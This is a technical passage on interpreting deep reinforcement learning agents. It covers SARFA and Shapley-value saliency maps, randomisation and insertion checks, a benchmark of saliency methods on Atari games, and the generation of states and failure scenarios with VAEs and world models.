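| Only the first falls by 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Only the last rises by 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |

The squared score is highest for the perturbation that leaves the policy unchanged, and it can't distinguish a fall in the chosen action's Q-value from a rise in the Q-value of an action the agent wasn't going to take. Scoring by the chosen action's Q-value separates those two cases, but gives the same score to a general decline in Q-values as to a decline that leaves the chosen action without the highest one. SARFA ranks the perturbations in the order wanted for explaining why the agent chose this action.

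When only the first value falls, the first action's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.42, so $\Delta p$ is 0.24. The relative probabilities of the other two actions don't change, so $K$ is 1 and the score is 0.49/1.24 = 0.39. When the last value rises, $\Delta p$ is 0.089. The relative probabilities of the other two actions change from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.50, 0.50), a divergence of 0.12, so $K$ is 0.89.

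The relevance part has very little effect in this example. Setting $K$ to 1 would raise the last score only from 0.162 to 0.164, and the divergence would have to reach about 12 to halve the score. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two inputs, so when $\Delta p$ is small, the score is close to $2\Delta p$ for most values of $K$. SARFA's advantage on such frames therefore comes almost entirely from comparing the chosen action with the others.

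The softmax also makes SARFA depend on the size of the rewards. With Q-values of (2, 1, 0), lowering the first to 1.5 halves its lead and scores 0.21. If the rewards were ten times larger, the Q-values would be (20, 10, 0), and halving the lead would score only 0.013, because the first action's probability would stay above 99%. Scores are also low when the lead is small. With a lead of 0.04, the average that Wang and colleagues measured in Seaquest, a perturbation that wipes out the lead scores at most about 0.02, even though a DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value and so would change its choice at just that point. SARFA scores are therefore safer to compare within one frame than between frames or games.

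A perturbation can also make the chosen action more likely. $\Delta p$ is then negative, and the formula generally gives a negative score, although Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1. An implementation needs a rule for negative scores. Setting them to zero is simple, but it hides anything on the screen that was making the action less likely.

For Atari, Puri and colleagues used the A3C agents and the blur from Greydanus and colleagues. Those agents output logits and a state value, so the logits presumably replaced the Q-values. They showed example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders on which SARFA's maps were more focused. Their measurements come from chess. They studied whether the maps help players, and they asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched the experts' choices better than the two older scores did, and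 the harmonic mean did better than either part alone or three other ways of combining them. But agreement with experts doesn't establish fidelity, since an agent may find a good move for reasons that no expert would give.

### A misprint in the formula

Huber, Limmer and André later compared SARFA with four other methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. The preprint prints $K$ as the divergence itself, which would reverse the divergence's effect on the score. In the example above, the fall in the first action would score 0, the rise in the last would score 0.10, and a fall in all three would give zero divided by zero. The 2022 journal version has $1/(1+D_{KL})$, as in Puri and colleagues' paper, so the preprint's form is most likely a write-up error. Neither version states which form the code used, but SARFA's good results on action choice in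 the benchmark would be surprising if the code had used the divergence. Anyone re-implementing the method can check their code by changing (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which should return 0.39.

### Perturbing several regions together

All the methods so far hide one thing at a time, so, like the blur map, they can miss information that appears twice. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car reaches a junction with a sign that gives a direction and a distance. The car turns right if it can read either one, and otherwise picks a side at random. Hiding only one doesn't change what the car does, so both would score zero, even though they are the only information the car uses.

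Huber and colleagues tested two methods from image classification that hide many regions at once. RISE multiplies the frame by each of many random masks. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar colour, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the agent's output from which patches remain. The model's weights are the saliency scores.

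*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit in a more principled way. Imagine revealing the features of a frame one after another in a random order, and noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr],$$

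where $F$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are visible. In the car example, revealing the direction first raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and revealing it second adds nothing. The direction therefore gets 0.25, and so does the distance. The two values add up to the full change of 0.5.

This still leaves open what the agent would do with part of its input missing. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over all the states the agent visits in which the visible features have their current values, so they don't need a fill. In a Pong frame, this would mean replacing a hidden region with whatever the agent actually encounters there when the rest of the screen looks the same.

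However, this average can give credit to something the network never uses. Suppose a Breakout agent uses the bricks but not the score digits. The digits still indicate roughly how many bricks are left, so knowing them changes the expected policy, and they can receive a Shapley value above zero. Filling the hidden region from any visited frame, whether or not it fits the visible part, ensures that an unused feature gets zero, but the combined frames may be impossible, such as a Pong screen with two balls. Investigators therefore have to choose between realistic frames and a score that credits only what the network uses. The simpler fills involve the same trade-off, though it is harder to see there.

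The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The formula covers every subset of features, and a 16 × 16 grid of patches has 2²⁵⁶ subsets, or about 10⁷⁷. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to predict the policy's average output for any set of visible features and another to output the Shapley values directly. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the results could be compared with exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. On versions with up to 36 features, both networks converged after roughly a million updates, but there were no exact values to compare with. Beechey and Şimşek also warn that stored experience covers a high-dimensional state space only sparsely. This would be a severe problem for Atari, since two frames from different games rarely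 match exactly over half the screen.

A smaller calculation may be enough in practice. Pong has a ball and two paddles, so computing exact Shapley values for these three objects takes only eight forward passes, one for each combination of masked objects. Filling the masked objects with the background colour would still produce some frames that never occur in the game, such as one without paddles.

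### Randomising the network

A saliency map ought to depend on what the network has learned. If replacing the trained weights with random numbers leaves the map looking the same, then the map is mainly a picture of the frame. Huber and colleagues adapted a test of this from work on image classifiers:

1. Make a saliency map for the trained agent.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
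3. Randomise the layer before that as well, and continue until no trained layer is left, making a new map each time.
4. Compare every new map with the original, using three measures of similarity.

They ran this on 1,000 frames from each of four games: Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents were DQNs, which play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two badly. For reference, pairs of randomly generated maps had average similarities between 0.01 and 0.04. The comparison allowed for maps that differed only in sign.

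Most of the methods depended clearly on the trained weights. The main exception was the original blur score, which depended little on the output layer, even though that layer computes each action's Q-value and so matters a great deal to the agent's choice. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference, and replacing the score with the chosen action's Q-value, which made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They concluded that the original score, because it included all actions, had been measuring a general increase in the entropy of the outputs.

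There may be a simpler explanation. If a blur changes the activity of the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and $W$ holds the weights of the output layer, the original score is $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. When $W$ contains independent random numbers with mean zero, this score is on average proportional to $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$, so the map shows how much each blur disturbs the hidden layer. A trained agent's map may look similar because large disturbances also tend to change the trained outputs. The replacement score uses a single row of $W$ and keeps the sign of the change, so random weights make some regions positive and others negative. Huber and colleagues both restricted the score to one action and stopped squaring the change. Squaring the change in the chosen action's Q-value would show which of the two mattered.

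LIME also appeared to fail on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps. This is probably a fault of the measure. LIME uses the same patches before and after randomisation, so the edges stay in place even when the scores change.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A method could depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong object.

### Revealing the frame in order of saliency

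The other check tests whether the pixels with the highest scores really have the most influence. Huber and colleagues used an *insertion metric*, which works as follows:

1. Start with a frame in which every pixel is black or random noise.
2. Restore the 84 pixels with the highest saliency, about 1.2% of the frame.
3. Run the agent and record its output for the action that the map explains.
4. Restore the next 84 pixels, and continue until the whole frame is back, which takes 84 steps.
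5. Plot the output against the number of pixels restored and measure the area under the curve.

If the map highlights the right pixels, the output should rise early and the area should be large. Huber and colleagues also scored random maps to see how large the area would be by chance.

They measured the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the original frame, to test whether a map explains the agent's view of the situation. To test whether it explains the choice of action, they measured the Q-value minus the plain average over all actions. If the Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the best action scores 2 − 1 = 1. They called this score an estimate of the advantage, although the usual definition weights each action by how often the policy takes it. By that definition, a DQN that always takes its best action would have an advantage of zero on every frame, so the plain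 average is more useful here.

The agents' responses to incomplete frames cast some doubt on the metric. Huber and colleagues first tried rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1, but the results became extremely variable. They suspected this was because the agents sometimes gave a completely black or random frame a higher value than the real one, which turned the rescaled curve upside down. The published areas suggest the same problem. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, a Q-value curve that rises steadily from zero to its original level can't have an area above 1, yet the best map for Frostbite scored 5.65. The partly restored frames must have had Q-values several times higher than the real frame. A map may therefore score well by finding pixels that make the agent overestimate a frame's value when they appear alone.

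### What the benchmark found

Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and tuned each method on ten frames, using the insertion metric itself. They then chose each method's best settings that took no more than three seconds per map. This limit lowered some methods' scores. Single-pixel black squares scored 6.76 on the combined tuning measure but took 11 seconds, so the final comparison used 2 × 2 pixel squares, which scored 2.33. SARFA's score fell from 7.03 to 1.46 for the same reason.

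The table shows the average areas with a black starting frame. "Occlusion" means covering small squares with black and scoring the chosen Q-value. SARFA also used black here, but in small circles. The LIME column shows the best result from three ways of dividing the frame.

| Game and output | Blur | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, Q-value | 0.66 | **3.08** | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
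| Breakout, Q-value | 3.04 | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 0.58 | **5.65** | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pacman, advantage | 0.15 | 1.23 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.20 | 0.59 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
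| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.26 | 0.28 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA was best at explaining the choice of action in three of the four games. Occlusion was generally strong at explaining the Q-value, though LIME beat it in Breakout and, narrowly, in Space Invaders. The maps also reflect the difference between explaining an action and explaining a Q-value. In the Ms. Pacman maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never highlighted the game score, while all the other methods frequently did. The score gives some information about how well the game is going, but the player doesn't need it to decide which way to turn.

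These rankings depended on the fill. When the insertion metric started from random noise, the black versions of occlusion and SARFA did badly. Switching occlusion to grey raised its Q-value result in Ms. Pacman from 0.54 to 2.98, and switching SARFA to blur raised its advantage result there from −0.74 to 1.12. But with those fills, both methods fell to roughly the level of random maps when the metric started from black. Blur was just as sensitive to the choice as a solid colour, although it had seemed like a way to avoid choosing one. RISE came closest to working in all conditions but was well behind the methods whose fill suited the test.

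When the test started from noise and used the advantage as the score, random maps narrowly beat all the methods in the original comparison in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Frostbite the random maps averaged 0.40 and the best method 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 over 1,000 frames, which gives a standard error of around 0.04 if the frames are independent. This suggests that no method did detectably better than chance there. Breakout had the largest standard deviations, often larger than the averages, so its rankings deserve less weight.

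Some of this may reflect the metric more than the maps. A black insertion test and a black occlusion map measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is unsurprising. Huber and colleagues excluded the reverse test, which deletes the most salient pixels first, because it was too similar to how the maps are made, and the same objection partly applies to insertion. Still, the results show that there is no single correct map of what matters on a frame. A black occlusion map shows only which objects change the agent's valuation when they are removed.

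The share of a method's saliency that falls on recognisable objects is a weak test of fidelity, because a program that outlined every object would get a perfect score without using any information about the agent. Beylier and colleagues used this measure to choose layer-wise relevance propagation, since that method put more saliency on objects than the blur or gradients did. The choice was reasonable for their study, which looked at how attention to objects changes during training.

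### A rule for choosing

1. Decide whether the question is about the agent's choice or its expectations. For the choice, use SARFA or the change in the chosen action's advantage. For expectations, use the state value or the chosen Q-value. Keep the sign of the change.
2. Use a fill that leaves a frame the game could have drawn. Where objects are easy to separate, paint over whole objects with the background colour.
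3. Repeat the map with a second fill. If a region is bright with only one of them, name that fill whenever describing the result.
4. Randomise the output layer and confirm that the map changes. Then compare the map with random ones on the insertion metric, using at least two starting frames.
5. Treat what remains as a hypothesis about the agent, and test it by changing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did.

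## Generating states the agent rates as good, bad or decisive

A saliency map explains a frame that somebody has already chosen. To learn which situations an agent rates as good or bad, an investigator can instead choose one of the agent's outputs and search for a frame that pushes it to an extreme. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal did this for about 50 Atari games and a driving simulator in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019; ICLR 2020). Searching through raw pixels had failed, so they searched through the output of a generator, a network trained on frames from the agent's own play.

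### Why optimising the pixels fails

The direct approach is *activation maximisation*. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient of a chosen output with respect to every pixel, adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats. The method works well on networks that classify photographs.

*An Atari Model Zoo* describes the set-up for DQN and for Rainbow, a later improvement on DQN. The search adjusts all 28,224 pixel values in a stack of four 84 × 84 images. It shifts the images by a few pixels between steps to get clearer pictures. For some pictures, it also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or brightness that doesn't help raise the output.

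Rupprecht and colleagues tried these remedies on a DQN, along with blurring, rotating, scaling and cropping. The search still produced *fooling examples*, images that raise the output but look nothing like the game. Dai and colleagues got similar results with their robot-arm agents. Maximising a filter in the second layer produced something like the red target the arm had to reach, but maximising the state value or an action produced structure they called "largely uninterpretable".

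The most thorough attempt is in *Understanding RL Vision*, which studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Beyond the first layer, activation maximisation produced only "featureless clouds of color". The researchers changed the amount of shifting, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives and retrained the agent on randomly drawn characters, but none of this helped. However, the patches of real frames that most activated the same layer showed coins, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms.

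Rupprecht and colleagues blamed the agents' features, which they thought were too simple to rebuild a game screen from. *Understanding RL Vision* gives the more specific explanation that the agent can play using shortcuts, such as recognising a small configuration of pixels, which work on game frames but behave unpredictably on other images. For example, a Pong agent could find the ball by responding to any small bright dot between the paddles. A screen full of dots might then raise its output more than any real ball does. This also explains why the real patches made sense when the optimised images didn't. The remedy is to restrict the search to images that look like the game.

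### A generator trained on the agent's frames

Rupprecht and colleagues based their generator on a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, the *latent vector*, and the decoder redraws the frame from that list. An arbitrary list of numbers may decode to nonsense, because the decoder was trained only on lists that came from real frames.

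A VAE's encoder instead outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training also pulls these distributions towards the standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a random draw from the standard normal should decode to a plausible frame. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) had already used a VAE to compress game frames into a simpler input for an agent.

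The generator here has 100 latent numbers, and its training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_p + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad \eta = 10^{-3},\ \lambda = 10^{-4}.$$

The first is the reconstruction loss, the squared error at each pixel multiplied by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_p=\sum_i w_i(\hat s_i-s_i)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\nabla_i\pi(s)|}{\sum_j|\nabla_j\pi(s)|},$$

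where $s$ is the real frame and $\hat s$ the redrawn one. The weight is the pixel's share of the policy's gradient, computed with guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency. Without the weight, a VAE tends to lose the ball. A ball of four pixels makes up 0.06% of an 84 × 84 frame, so leaving it out costs almost nothing. If the ball accounts for 10% of the gradient, its pixels count about 176 times as much as they would under equal weights.

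The second loss compares the agent's outputs on the original frame $s$ and the redrawn frame $\hat s$, $\mathcal{L}_a=\lVert q(s)-q(\hat s)\rVert^2$, where $q$ is the list of Q-values for a DQN. It penalises a redrawn frame that looks right to a person but changes what the agent does.

The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distributions and the standard normal. For each latent number it equals

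$$\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2).$$

The penalty is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. It rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2 while $\sigma$ stays at 1, and to 1.81 if $\sigma$ shrinks to 0.1 while the mean stays at zero. It therefore grows when the encoder places a frame far from the centre or specifies a number very precisely.

### The procedure

1. Let the trained agent play, with a random action one time in ten, and save 10,000 frames.
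2. Train the generator on them with the three losses. This took about four hours on one graphics card. The agent's weights stay fixed.
3. Choose a target function $T$ of the agent's outputs.
4. Start from a random point $x=(\mu,\sigma)$ in the latent space.
5. Decode a frame, run the agent on it, and compute the energy

$$E(x)=T\bigl(q(g(x,z))\bigr)+\alpha R(x),$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $z$ is the random noise in the draw, and $R$ is the same Kullback–Leibler penalty as in training.

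6. Compute the gradient of $E$ back through the agent and the decoder, move $x$ a small step downhill, and repeat from step 5.
7. Start again from other random points, and look at all the results together.

The penalty $R$ keeps the search in the region of latent space where the decoder has learned to generate frames. The search can drift to latent vectors that decode to fooling examples if $\alpha$ is small, while a large $\alpha$ makes every result look like an average frame.

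For Atari, the generator produces a colour frame, and a weighted sum of the colour channels converts it to greyscale before the agent receives it. This conversion has to be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through it.

### Target functions and their signs

For a DQN, the simplest target is one action's Q-value. The others combine all the Q-values, using a smooth version of the maximum:

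$$T^-(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

The smooth maximum $T^-(q)$ is an average of the Q-values that gives the largest values the most weight. A high $\beta$ brings it close to the true maximum, and $\beta=0$ gives the plain average. The smooth minimum is $T^+(q)=-T^-(-q)$, and the gap between the two is $T^\pm(q)=T^-(q)-T^+(q)$.

The paper is unclear about signs. It minimises the energy, so for the action "left" it defines the target as minus the Q-value. But minimising $T^+$ or $T^\pm$ as printed would produce the opposite of what the text describes. The table shows whether to minimise or maximise each formula as printed.

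| Target | Formula | Direction | Frames it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | $-q_a$ | Minimise | Action $a$ has a high Q-value |
| $T^-$ | Smooth maximum | Minimise | Even the best action is bad |
| $T^+$ | Smooth minimum | Maximise | Even the worst action is good |
| $T^\pm$ | Smooth maximum minus smooth minimum | Maximise | One action is far better than another |
| $S^+$ | $\sum_i q_i$ | Maximise | A random action would do well |
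| $S^-$ | $-\sum_i q_i$ | Maximise | A random action would do badly |

The procedure above maximises a target if the target has a minus sign in front of it in the energy. The paper also lists an $S^\pm$ but gives no formula for it.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and one frame has Q-values of (1, 2, 5). The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 148.41, so the smooth maximum is 759.56 / 158.52 = 4.79. The smooth minimum is 1.32 and the gap is 3.47. For a second frame with Q-values of (4, 4.5, 5), the smooth maximum is 4.66, the smooth minimum is 4.34 and the gap is 0.32. The best action is worth 5 on both frames, but the choice of action matters much only on the first. $T^\pm$ would favour the first frame, while $T^+$ and $S^+$ would favour the second.

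$\beta$ has to suit the scale of the Q-values. If the first frame's Q-values were ten times smaller, (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), the true gap would be 0.4, but the smooth gap at $\beta=1$ would be only 0.06. Raising $\beta$ to 10 would increase the smooth gap to 0.35. Someone applying these targets to a new agent should first compute them on a few hundred recorded frames and check that they order the frames sensibly.

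### What the Atari frames showed

Many of the generated frames are easy to interpret. In Seaquest, $T^-$ produced a frame from shortly before the end of the game. In Name This Game, $T^\pm$ produced a diver near the air pipe, where reaching the pipe prevents suffocation. In Kung Fu Master, $T^\pm$ produced a fighter low on health with enemies on both sides.

Rupprecht and colleagues also used $T^\pm$ to generate frames for a Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm. The frames showed submarines low on oxygen or close to enemies. This agent has no Q-values, and they don't specify what they used instead. If they used the logits, the target finds frames where the policy strongly prefers one action, though the choice may have little effect on reward.

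Rupprecht and colleagues generated Seaquest frames that maximised one of a DQN's Q-values at a time, and many of the frames showed low or very low oxygen. The submarine has to surface when oxygen is low, so such frames make sense for "up", but they appeared for every other action too. The researchers concluded that the agent hadn't learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not in collisions.

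The agent keeps suffocating in its games, which confirms that it has a problem with oxygen. The generated frames are weaker evidence, for two reasons. First, the agent spends much of its time short of air, so the generator's 10,000 training frames must contain many low oxygen meters, and low-oxygen frames might appear whatever target is being optimised. Comparing how common they are among the optimised frames and among random draws from the generator would settle this. Second, in the Seaquest agent that Wang and colleagues measured, the best two actions had almost equal Q-values. If this agent is similar, maximising the Q-value of "left" and maximising the Q-value of "up" are nearly the same search, and both find frames with a high state value. Maximising an action's Q-value minus the average over all actions would show what makes the agent prefer that action.

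Training may explain the flaw better than a failure of understanding does. These agents trained for only two million steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. At that discount, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6% of its value, so an agent has little reason to stop shooting and get air until the meter is nearly empty.

### The driving agent and the pedestrians

Rupprecht and colleagues built a driving simulator and trained agents in it with A2C. They rewarded one agent for speed and for avoiding pedestrians, then generated frames that maximised the brake action. Cars and people appeared prominently, as they should, but some frames showed an empty road. They interpreted the empty-road frames as a habit of braking for no reason, which they describe as a well-known problem in driving.

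For a second experiment, the researchers trained an agent among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 frames with low expected reward. The frames contained traffic lights, junctions and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected the agent didn't treat hitting people as serious. They moved it to a version of the simulator where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

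The prediction was correct, but the missing collisions have another possible cause. The generator learned from frames of the same careful pedestrians, and those frames probably never showed a person right in front of a moving car. It might have failed to draw one for any agent, including one that gave such a scene a very low value. The weighted reconstruction loss makes the cause harder to identify. If the policy's gradient on pedestrians is small, errors in drawing them add little to the loss, so they may be missing because of the generator's training rather than the search.

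Two simple checks would help distinguish a blind spot in the agent from a limitation of the generator. One is to pass recorded frames with pedestrians through the encoder and decoder and see whether the pedestrians still appear. The other is to place a pedestrian in front of the car in the simulator and read the state value directly. If the value hardly falls, the agent has the blind spot, whether or not the generator can draw pedestrians.

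### Testing the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues tested the redrawn frames by letting the agents play with only those frames as input. If the generator loses something important, the score should fall. The table shows average scores over 20 runs.

| Frames the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Redrawn by a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
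| Redrawn with weighted reconstruction but no agreement loss | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Redrawn with all three losses | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, weighting by the gradient recovers about half of the loss, and the agreement term recovers the rest. In Q*bert, the agent scores less than half its normal score even with the full method, so drawing conclusions about that agent from generated frames is risky. The agent's score is a good test because it measures what matters for the agent's decisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the same test for learned models of an environment, which can have low reconstruction error and still get the important details wrong.

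A high score doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the frames, though. The agreement loss trains the decoder to reproduce the agent's outputs, which it can do using faint patterns that a person wouldn't notice. A frame could then look like a harmless patch of sea while the agent responds to something else in it. Running a second, separately trained agent on the same reconstructions would be a useful check, since patterns tuned to one network may not work on another. The test also covers only frames from ordinary play, while the search deliberately seeks out extreme states, on which the decoder has had less training.

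Rupprecht and colleagues also tested whether the generated frames were new by comparing them with the nearest frame in the training set. They counted a pixel as different if a colour channel changed by at least 25%. In 73% of the samples, more than 20% of the pixels differed, and the average was 25%. These figures appear to come from the driving simulator, since the paper compares them with the shared layout of road, buildings and sky. They show that the generator isn't copying its training frames, but the situations may still not be new, because a blurred building or a slightly different camera position also changes many pixels. A useful baseline would be how much a fresh frame from the simulator differs from its nearest training frame.

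### Reading the samples

The supplement shows four random samples for each game, made with the same settings, which protects against showing only the best pictures. But the researchers chose one target per game and interpreted the frames by eye. They report that "many" Seaquest samples showed low oxygen but give no count. Because oxygen, lives and enemies are all visible, a person can find some explanation for most frames. It would be more careful to write down what to look for, generate perhaps 100 frames for the target and 100 random ones, and have somebody label them without knowing which is which.

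A generated frame may also show a state that the game can never reach. For example, the decoder can draw a full oxygen meter beside a submarine that has been under water for a minute, or three enemies in a lane where the game allows two. The agent still produces outputs for such a frame, but they may not affect how it plays.

Sorting the recorded frames by the same target function avoids this problem, because all of them come from real games. It takes only 10,000 passes through the agent and no generator. Rupprecht and colleagues did something similar when they retrieved the recorded frame whose target score was closest to that of one generated Seaquest frame. The recorded frame showed the submarine in a similar situation, with the enemies in different places. They argue correctly that stored frames can't reveal unseen situations, but generation is worth the extra work only where it finds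 something missing from the top recorded frames.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited game states directly instead of generating images. They trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, using the game's symbols instead of pixels as input. They could then add or remove a diamond, or the iron pickaxe needed to collect it, and compare the state values. In 95.61% of the cases they tried, the value was highest with both the diamond and the pickaxe present. This result is quantitative, whereas Rupprecht and colleagues relied on impressions. However, the investigator has to decide which edits to test, whereas a search can find something nobody had considered.

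### From single frames to sequences

A single generated frame can't show an agent with memory getting into a bad situation over time. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* (Chiswick, Braun and colleagues) and an unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, extend the method to short sequences. The generator is a VAE whose decoder contains the trained agent, with its weights fixed, and a network that simulates the game. At each step, the agent picks an action and the simulated game responds. Because every part is differentiable, an investigator can optimise the latent vector for something that happens over time.

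Chiswick and colleagues used this to find sequences in which the state value rises or falls, by taking the difference between the state values in the second half of the sequence and those in the first. A sharp fall is useful because it indicates a failure the agent did not anticipate. $T^-$ can't single out such moments because it searches only for frames the agent already rates as bad.

*Saliency as causality* simulated CoinRun with black backgrounds to make it easier to learn, and play sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. The simulation always took the agent's most likely action, so it never produced failures caused by less likely ones.

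### Searching for failures with world models

Generators that predict how an environment will respond to actions, called *world models*, have improved a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DIAMOND, which trains an agent entirely inside a learned simulation of an Atari game. However, most recent searches for failures concern robots and cars, and their targets are situations where the agent actually fails, whereas Rupprecht and colleagues looked for situations that the agent *rates* as bad. The results can differ completely, because an agent may give a high value to a situation in which it is about to fail.

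*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over starting configurations, such as the layout of a car park or the bends in a road. It uses a world model trained on the log of the agent's training, and the model includes a component that imitates the agent's actions. The model simulates several episodes from each configuration. At every step, it predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. The failure score is the product of these two probabilities, summed over the steps. If an episode has a 20% chance of ending at step 1, where the failure probability is 90%, and otherwise ends at step 2, where the failure probability is 10%, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

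The 50 most promising configurations then go to the real simulator. With the best search method for each task, an average of 14.5 produced new failures in parking, 21.5 in keeping a humanoid robot upright and 12.2 in driving. The best combinations using earlier prediction models found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid wasn't statistically significant. Random configurations produced 0.5 in parking. The simulator can run every candidate, so unreachable frames aren't an issue, and nobody has to interpret a picture to decide whether the agent failed. The simulator check is essential because more than half of the predicted failures weren't new failures.

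Xu and colleagues also found that outcomes in training logs can be out of date, because the agent keeps changing while it trains. A configuration recorded as a failure may no longer be one. When they re-ran the configurations with the final agent, the outcome changed for 2% of them in parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% in driving.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the latent search of Rupprecht and colleagues. It uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video by removing a little of the noise at a time. Given the starting images and the robot's actions, the initial noise determines the video, so it can serve as the latent vector. Seo and colleagues show the video to a vision-language model, ask whether a described event such as a collision occurs, and adjust the noise until the model gives "yes" a high probability.

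A second term keeps the noise similar to what the model received in training. The driving model's noise has 921,600 numbers, and almost every random draw has a length close to 960, the square root of that count. The term therefore penalises other lengths, as well as visible patterns in the noise. In a toy driving task where the true dynamics were known, the search generated impossible failures when this term was left out. On robot manipulation, the method with this term detected 94% of real failures, compared with 54% for random sampling.

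Seo and colleagues' experiments also show the problem with the missing pedestrians. They tried to steer two versions of the same driving model towards a collision. The version fine-tuned on collision videos generated collisions, but the original, which had never been trained on them, could not, even with the search pushing it towards one. An investigator with only the original model could easily have concluded that the car was safe.

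*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successful robot demonstrations still produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. This may be because an arm slightly out of place looks much like the training videos, while a crash doesn't. Including failures in the training data is safer. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects them by adding noise to the controls, moving objects and recording half-trained versions of the agent, and *FailureGen* (2026) also adapts its model on both successful and failed runs. This would be easy to do in Atari, where copies of the agent saved early in training lose in many different ways.

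*WorldFailBench* (2026) compared generated episodes with reference runs and found that models could predict success rates well but still misrepresent which failures occurred and when. They also tended to understate how much a change to the scene affected success.

Generated failures therefore need to be confirmed outside the model, and this can be done even for robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team edited pictures of a robot's workspace to add hazards and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things. The video model had faults, including objects that appeared from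 nowhere, so a failure seen only in the generated video could have come from the model rather than the robot.

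## Generating the nearest frame in which the agent acts differently

Someone watching a replay often wants to know why the agent went left at a particular moment instead of right. A *counterfactual state* is a second frame, changed as little as possible from the real one, on which the agent does go right. The difference between the two frames is the explanation. A search for an agent's best or worst frame can end far from any moment of actual play, but this search starts from a real frame and has to stay close to it. The new frame must also look like the game, though it doesn't need to show a good, bad or decisive moment.

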